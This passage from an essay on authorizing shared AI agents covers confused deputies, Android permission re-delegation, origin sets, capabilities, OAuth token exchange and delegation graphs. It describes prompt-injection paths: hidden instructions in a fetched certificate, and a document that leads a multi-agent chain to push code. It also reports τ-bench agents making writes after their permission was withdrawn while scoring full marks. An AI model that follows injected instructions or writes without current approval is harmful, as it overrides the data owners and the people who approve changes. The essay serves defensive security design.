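His remedy puts the last check in the service that stores the data. The service locks the record, confirms that the approval is current and covers this exact change, and writes the change before releasing the lock. Checking shortly beforehand is much weaker. In a test on three services, rechecking only the record that the agent was about to change let through nine of twelve unauthorised writes, while the locked check let through none. If approvals are stored in a different system, that system issues a single-use reservation that expires soon. The approver can't revoke the reservation before it expires, so a shorter expiry is safer but makes more legitimate writes fail.

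The whole exchange took about 50 milliseconds with the reservation, and Santos-Grueiro's software added less than one millisecond of that in nearly every comparison with a simpler authoriser. Simultaneous changes to the same record are a bigger problem. When sixteen agents tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, and the other fifteen would have needed fresh approval.

He also ran three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew permission just before the first write. Every model except Qwen, which seldom finished a task, made the unauthorised change in all three of its runs. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. Published success rates for agents may therefore include work the agents had no permission to do.

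Requiring approval for an exact change comes closer to checking what the invoker is entitled to do than anything in ScopeGate or AgentCap. If Dana tried to change Bob's balance and nobody had approved that edit, the service would refuse. But somebody must decide whether to approve each request, and the design assumes that this person and the policy are right. When Ruth shared her agent, she let everyone use her access in advance without approving any specific change, and that permission lasts until she withdraws it.

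### Shared agents and generous creators

ScopeGate, AgentCap and Santos-Grueiro's tests all omit the ordinary case of one agent serving many colleagues with different rights. Some newer benchmarks simulate it. *CoSec* (2026) comes closest to the right question, because a rule hidden from the agent determines whether the requester may have it perform the requested action on that object and send the result to that destination. *GateMem* (2026) has many people query one shared memory, including some who have a plausible reason to ask but aren't authorised to see the answer. *Harness-MU* (2026) adds requesters who fake authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play.

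In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), each confidential item has a list of people who may receive it, but the item is also in the model's context. The model therefore decides whom to tell, so the benchmark measures the kind of judgement that Quarkslab advises against using as a security boundary. Even a model with an excellent score would not make Ruth's free-form query tool safe. The scenarios are also constructed, and a real company's agent might encounter far more clumsy requests from curious employees and far less social engineering.

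Research on creators who attach more authority than they intend is harder to find. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after the weaker one has failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points by showing the model how much privilege each tool carries. They regard this as a low-overhead addition to enforcement, not a replacement. In both experiments the powerful tool was already available, and neither examined why a creator would have attached it.

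Surapani and colleagues list nine things that an authorization benchmark should measure, including confused-deputy attacks, out-of-date permissions and wrongly refused requests. Even this list starts from permissions that somebody has already granted. Testing whether creators meant to grant them would take a different kind of study, in which researchers ask people like Duffy what they meant to share and compare the answers with what their agents can access.

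## Telling rightful delegation from misuse

When Dana changes her password, `passwd` writes to a file that she can't open. When a Tymshare customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the compiler also wrote to a file that he couldn't open. Each program used its own authority at the request of someone who lacked it. An operating system that blocked every such write would have saved the billing records, but then only the administrator could have changed a password. A rule that allows one write and blocks the other must depend on more than what the person could do directly.

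### Reducing an app to its caller's permissions

Android phones had this problem long before AI agents did. The phone's owner gives each app its own permissions, such as using the camera or sending texts, and apps can message each other. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app that lacks a permission gets another app to use that permission on its behalf.

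Researchers collected 872 Android apps, 16 preinstalled and 856 popular ones from Android's app market. Of these, 320 held permissions and had a part that any app could contact. This makes misuse possible but doesn't prove it, so the researchers looked for working attacks on the preinstalled apps and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them. For example, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own screen sent it a message, but it accepted the same message from any app. The tool used to search the apps' code missed some routes through it, so there were probably more vulnerabilities.

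Their defence, IPC Inspection (the initials stand for inter-process communication), applies the intersection rule whenever one app contacts another. If a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the phone reduces D's permissions to

P(D) ∩ P(R)

If D then contacts a third app, the reduction carries over to that app. The phone normally starts a separate copy of D for the request, so the owner can keep using the original with all its permissions. Reducing permissions this way stopped every attack the researchers had found. It also didn't rely on the deputies' developers, who have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't harm their own app.

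However, it would have broken some useful apps. ZXing, a barcode scanner, uses the camera for other apps and asks the phone's owner first. One of those apps, Beer Cloud, identifies a beer from its barcode and finds nearby bars that serve it. Beer Cloud has no camera permission, so ZXing would lose the camera whenever Beer Cloud called it. To keep working, Beer Cloud would have to request camera access for itself, and could then take pictures without ZXing. A file browser that shares files through Gmail would similarly need internet access. In these cases, a rule meant to limit privilege would lead developers to request more permissions. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 intentionally offered services to other apps, used such services, or both, so their developers might have had to make changes.

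Felt and colleagues suggested asking the phone's owner to grant the missing permission for a single request. That makes sense on a phone, where the same person granted both apps their permissions. In the leave example, Dana is at the screen, but she has no right to grant access to the table. The permission prompt would have to go to Ruth, who would be back to handling every enquiry herself.

IPC Inspection leaves an app's permissions alone when the app receives a reply. Beer Cloud needs its location permission after ZXing returns a barcode, but ZXing lacks that permission, so limiting Beer Cloud to ZXing's permissions would have broken it completely. The researchers knew that a malicious reply could mislead an app but thought such attacks were uncommon. They are a main concern for AI agents, because much of what an agent reads arrives as replies from its tools. An agent that fetched a stranger's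 medical certificate through a tool would keep all its permissions after reading an instruction hidden in the certificate.

### What a person may cause

Under the first definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, `passwd` is a confused deputy even when it works properly. The paper later refines that definition. Each request starts with an origin set, which records what the requester is entitled to cause, including things she may not do herself. For instance, a customer can't move money between banks, but she may be entitled to cause a payment. If she is, a payment gateway acts rightfully when it uses its own banking access to make the payment.

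The paper's opposite example is a request whose origin set contains only "convert file r". No program that handles the request may write to r, even if the program has permission, because the requester was not entitled to cause that. The requester's origin set does not apply to a program's own housekeeping, because the program is then acting for itself, as Hardy's compiler did when it updated its statistics file. A confused deputy is therefore a program that acts on a target named in a request in a way that the requester was not entitled to cause.

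If several programs handle a request in turn, each receives a set of permissions no larger than the previous program's, and needs evidence that its step follows from the one before. The paper proves that a confused deputy can't occur in a valid chain like this. The proof is short because the conclusion nearly restates the rule.

Suppose Ruth asks her own agent for Bob's balance, and then Dana asks the same agent for it. Both times, the database receives Ruth's credential and a query for row 418. If it checks nothing else, it must either refuse Ruth or serve Dana. To tell the requests apart, the database or some program in front of it must identify who caused each one.

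For the leave agent, the origin set can be very small. Dana is employee 417, so hers is

O = {(report balance, employee 417)}

The database has no operation called "report balance", so the system also needs a translation into operations that it does have:

(report balance, employee n) → (read `days_left`, row n)

Here is how the check treats two requests from Dana:

| | Dana asks for her own balance | Dana asks for Bob's balance |
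|---|---|---|
| What Dana may cause | Report balance, employee 417 | Report balance, employee 417 |
| What this permits in the database | Read `days_left`, row 417 | Read `days_left`, row 417 |
| What the tool is about to do | Read `days_left`, row 417 | Read `days_left`, row 418 |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The intersection rule would block both requests, as it does in Business Central, while an agent with attached authority and a general query tool would allow both.

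Under the paper's scheme, a request can also start with only part of what the person is allowed to cause. If Dana asks the agent to summarise a medical certificate, the origin set for that request needs to contain only "summarise this certificate". A hidden instruction to email the leave table would then fail, as would one to look up Dana's own balance. The own-row tool alone wouldn't block the balance lookup, because it returns her balance whenever the model calls it.

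### Who writes the set

The result depends on the contents of the origin set and the translation. A file converter usually has to save its output, so a careless developer might translate "convert file r" into "read r and write r". The program may then overwrite the original, which the paper's example was meant to prevent. The theorem would still hold, because the paper treats this as an error in the policy. The paper leaves writing and checking translations to future work.

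Ruth could write the basic rule for all 2,000 employees in one line if the company's records link each sign-in to an employee number. Exceptions would take longer. A manager needs her team's balances before she approves leave, and someone standing in for her needs them for two weeks. When people wrote to HR, Ruth could handle these cases as they came up, but now she has to anticipate them.

For leave balances, row-level permissions in the database would still be simpler. But some entitlements cover an operation without covering all the data it uses. Dana is allowed to replace her password with `passwd`, but her line in the password file also contains the date the password expires. If she could write to the line directly, she could change that date too. An origin set can include "replace my password" without letting her edit the rest of the line.

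Requests in ordinary language are harder to match to a set. "Can I take the week after the conference off?" doesn't name an employee or a row. The model will probably have to work out which balance and which dates Dana means. If it also decided what Dana was entitled to, anyone who misled it could expand her permissions.

It would be safer to let Dana's sign-in determine the largest set of entitlements the agent can have, and let the model choose only from within that set. A wrong choice could then cause a needless refusal or leave the agent with more of Dana's entitlements than the task requires, but it couldn't open Bob's row.

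Dana might also ask, "Who in my team could cover for me in June?" To answer, a tool has to read her colleagues' absences, even if Dana should see only a list of names. Ruth could add "list available colleagues" to the set and have ordinary code check the absences, so that the model never receives the records. But Dana could still work out when each colleague is away by asking about every week of the year. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds" among the main gaps in agent authorization, presumably meaning limits on what someone can learn by combining many permitted answers.

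An agent's housekeeping can also be hard to tell from misuse. When a timer starts the leave agent on Monday, the agent acts for itself, with its own origin set. If it then reads a leave request containing a hidden instruction, the lookup that follows might count as the agent's own housekeeping, although a stranger caused it. *Proof-of-Continuity* acknowledges that a misled program could mislabel an action this way, and leaves prevention to the surrounding system. The paper doesn't build such a system or test the model in practice.

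### Passing the permission with the name

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which avoid the need to judge a file name. A modern UNIX system can provide something similar with file descriptors. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks that the program has permission and returns a descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The program can then pass the open file to another program.

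In Hardy's case, a launcher program would open the debugging file with the user's permissions and pass it to the compiler, say as descriptor 3. The administrator would provide the statistics file as descriptor 4. The compiler would write debugging output to 3 and statistics to 4, so it would always specify whose authority it was using. If the user named the billing file, the launcher couldn't open it, and the compiler would never receive a descriptor for it.

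Capabilities work only if the compiler can't also open files by name with its own authority. Felt and colleagues decided against capabilities for Android partly because a badly written deputy could use its own capabilities instead of the requester's. They wanted a defence that worked even when developers were careless.

Dana can't get her leave balance this way. She has no permission to open the table, so her launcher would have nothing to pass to the agent. `passwd` has the same problem, since Dana can't open the password file either. Passing capabilities stops a program from mistakenly using its own authority on a caller's behalf, but Dana needs the agent to use authority she doesn't have.

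Someone who already has access must therefore create a narrower capability and give it to Dana. Ruth could set up a small service that issues one capability per employee, each of which returns only the number of days that employee has left. The company's sign-in system would give Dana hers, and she would pass it to the agent with her question, so the agent would not need a credential for the whole table. Dana could still type 418, but she would have no capability for Bob's balance. This would be a good design, but Ruth would still have to decide who gets which capability, just as she had to write the origin set.

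*Proof-of-Continuity* points out that a capability protects against confusion only in the call it arrives with. If the agent receives Bob's capability in the morning and uses it in Dana's conversation that afternoon, the service will return Bob's balance. To prevent this, either the agent has to discard capabilities when a conversation ends, or the service has to accept each one only within the conversation it came from.

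### Tokens that name the person and the agent

Many company services already accept OAuth tokens, and rebuilding them around capabilities would be a lot of work. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way for a program to exchange one token for another. The new token can identify both the person who made the request and the program acting for her.

Suppose Dana has signed in and asks for her balance. The agent platform sends the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, one token that identifies Dana as the subject and another that identifies the leave agent as the actor. It also specifies which service it wants to call. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. It can base that decision on a field in Dana's token called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for her. If it agrees, it issues a token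 such as this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "leave-service",
  "exp": 1791331260,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "leave.balance",
  "act": { "sub": "leave-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the token's issuer, the service that should accept it and when it expires. `sub` identifies the subject, `scope` limits what the token can be used for, and `act` identifies the actor. Issuers typically sign such tokens, so neither Dana nor the model could change `sub` to "bob" without invalidating the signature.

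If the platform sends only Dana's token, the new token has no `act` field. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the leave service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. If the new token includes both names, the service can log who asked and which agent made the call. None of the arrangements with a stored sign-in or a service account could do this on their own.

But the token doesn't determine what the service does with those names. Three leave services could receive the same token and apply different rules:

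| Rule in the leave service | Dana's own balance | Bob's balance |
|---|---|---|
| The subject must have access to the table | Refused | Refused |
| The actor must be the leave agent | Allowed | Allowed |
| The actor must be the leave agent, and the row must belong to the subject | Allowed | Refused |

Only the last rule does what Ruth wants. The standard leaves such policies to each deployment, so an administrator who sees both names in a log can't conclude that the service checked Dana's entitlement.

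It does set one rule for chains of agents: services may record earlier actors but must not use them in access decisions. For example, if a general HR assistant passes Dana's question to the leave agent, the token can list the assistant as an earlier actor inside the `act` field. Red Hat's demonstration, by contrast, limits access to the permissions that all agents in the chain share.

The standard is also designed for a subject who lends rights to an actor. Ruth's arrangement has three parties, because Ruth lends the access, the agent uses it and Dana makes the request. If Dana is the subject, the leave service has to look up Ruth's grant in its own rules. If Ruth is the subject and the agent is the actor, the standard has no field for Dana that the service may use in its decision. The company could add its own field, but other companies' services wouldn't be able to interpret it.

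In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. They also lack a way to classify the actor, for example as an AI agent or a conventional program.

Withdrawing a grant can also be slow. The exchange creates no lasting link between Dana's original token and the agent's new one, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. Limiting the agent's token to a lifetime of about a minute reduces the damage.

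### Grants with limits and conditions

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stores delegations in a central graph instead of in tokens. The graph records relationships such as "Ruth may view this folder" and "Ruth has delegated to this agent". Before an agent acts, a controller looks up whether the current relationships allow it. If Ruth removes her delegation, the next lookup fails. This works only if every action the agent takes goes through the controller.

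An agent's delegated authority can be limited in several ways. A scoped delegation covers only some resources or actions, and a conditional one holds only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network or until 6 p.m. Other delegations cap how many times agents may pass the authority on, or require several people to approve the grant.

An agent may view a resource only if someone who may view it has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. Ibrahim and Li prove that the controller allows an agent's request only when both conditions hold. They also prove that adding agents to an existing permission system doesn't change what any person may do. The proofs assume the company has set up the system correctly, and they don't show that authority always narrows as one agent passes it to another.

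In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent access to documents and another the right to change code. One of the documents contains an instruction to push the code into production. The agent reading it can't do so because it has no access to the code. But it might repeat the instruction in its report to the planner, which could ask the coding agent to carry it out. The controller would then find a valid delegation from Alice and allow the change.

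Ibrahim and Li measured how much their additions slowed down permission checks. They used artificial data modelled on Google Drive, with up to 1,000 people and about 786,000 relationships, and on Slack, with up to 1,200 people and about 387,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest cases the average time roughly doubled, partly because a few checks were very slow. The runs with agents changed the graph, while the comparison runs only read it, so the extra rules may not account for all of the difference. The benchmark included no language model and no attacks.

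For Ruth's agent, the proof leaves out the person who matters most, the one making the request. Suppose Ruth delegates to the agent and Dana then asks it for Bob's balance. The controller checks whether the leave agent may view row 418 and allows the request because Ruth may view the row, she has delegated to the agent, and the agent has an active session. The theorem requires only that some person with access has delegated to the agent, so it holds even though the request came from Dana.

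This becomes riskier when several people delegate to the same agent. The published rules don't require the session and the delegation to come from the same person, so Dana could start the session while Ruth's delegation supplied the access. If someone from payroll also delegated to the agent, it could draw on that person's access in every conversation, within the same part of the organisation.

The company could give each employee a separate agent identity that only that employee can delegate to. Dana's agent would then have no more access than Dana, so she would have to write to HR again. Ruth could probably do better by making her own delegation valid only on the condition that the requester's employee number matches the one in the row. Ibrahim and Li's system accepts conditions of this kind, though they don't describe this one. As with the own-row tool, Dana's number would have to come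 from her sign-in.
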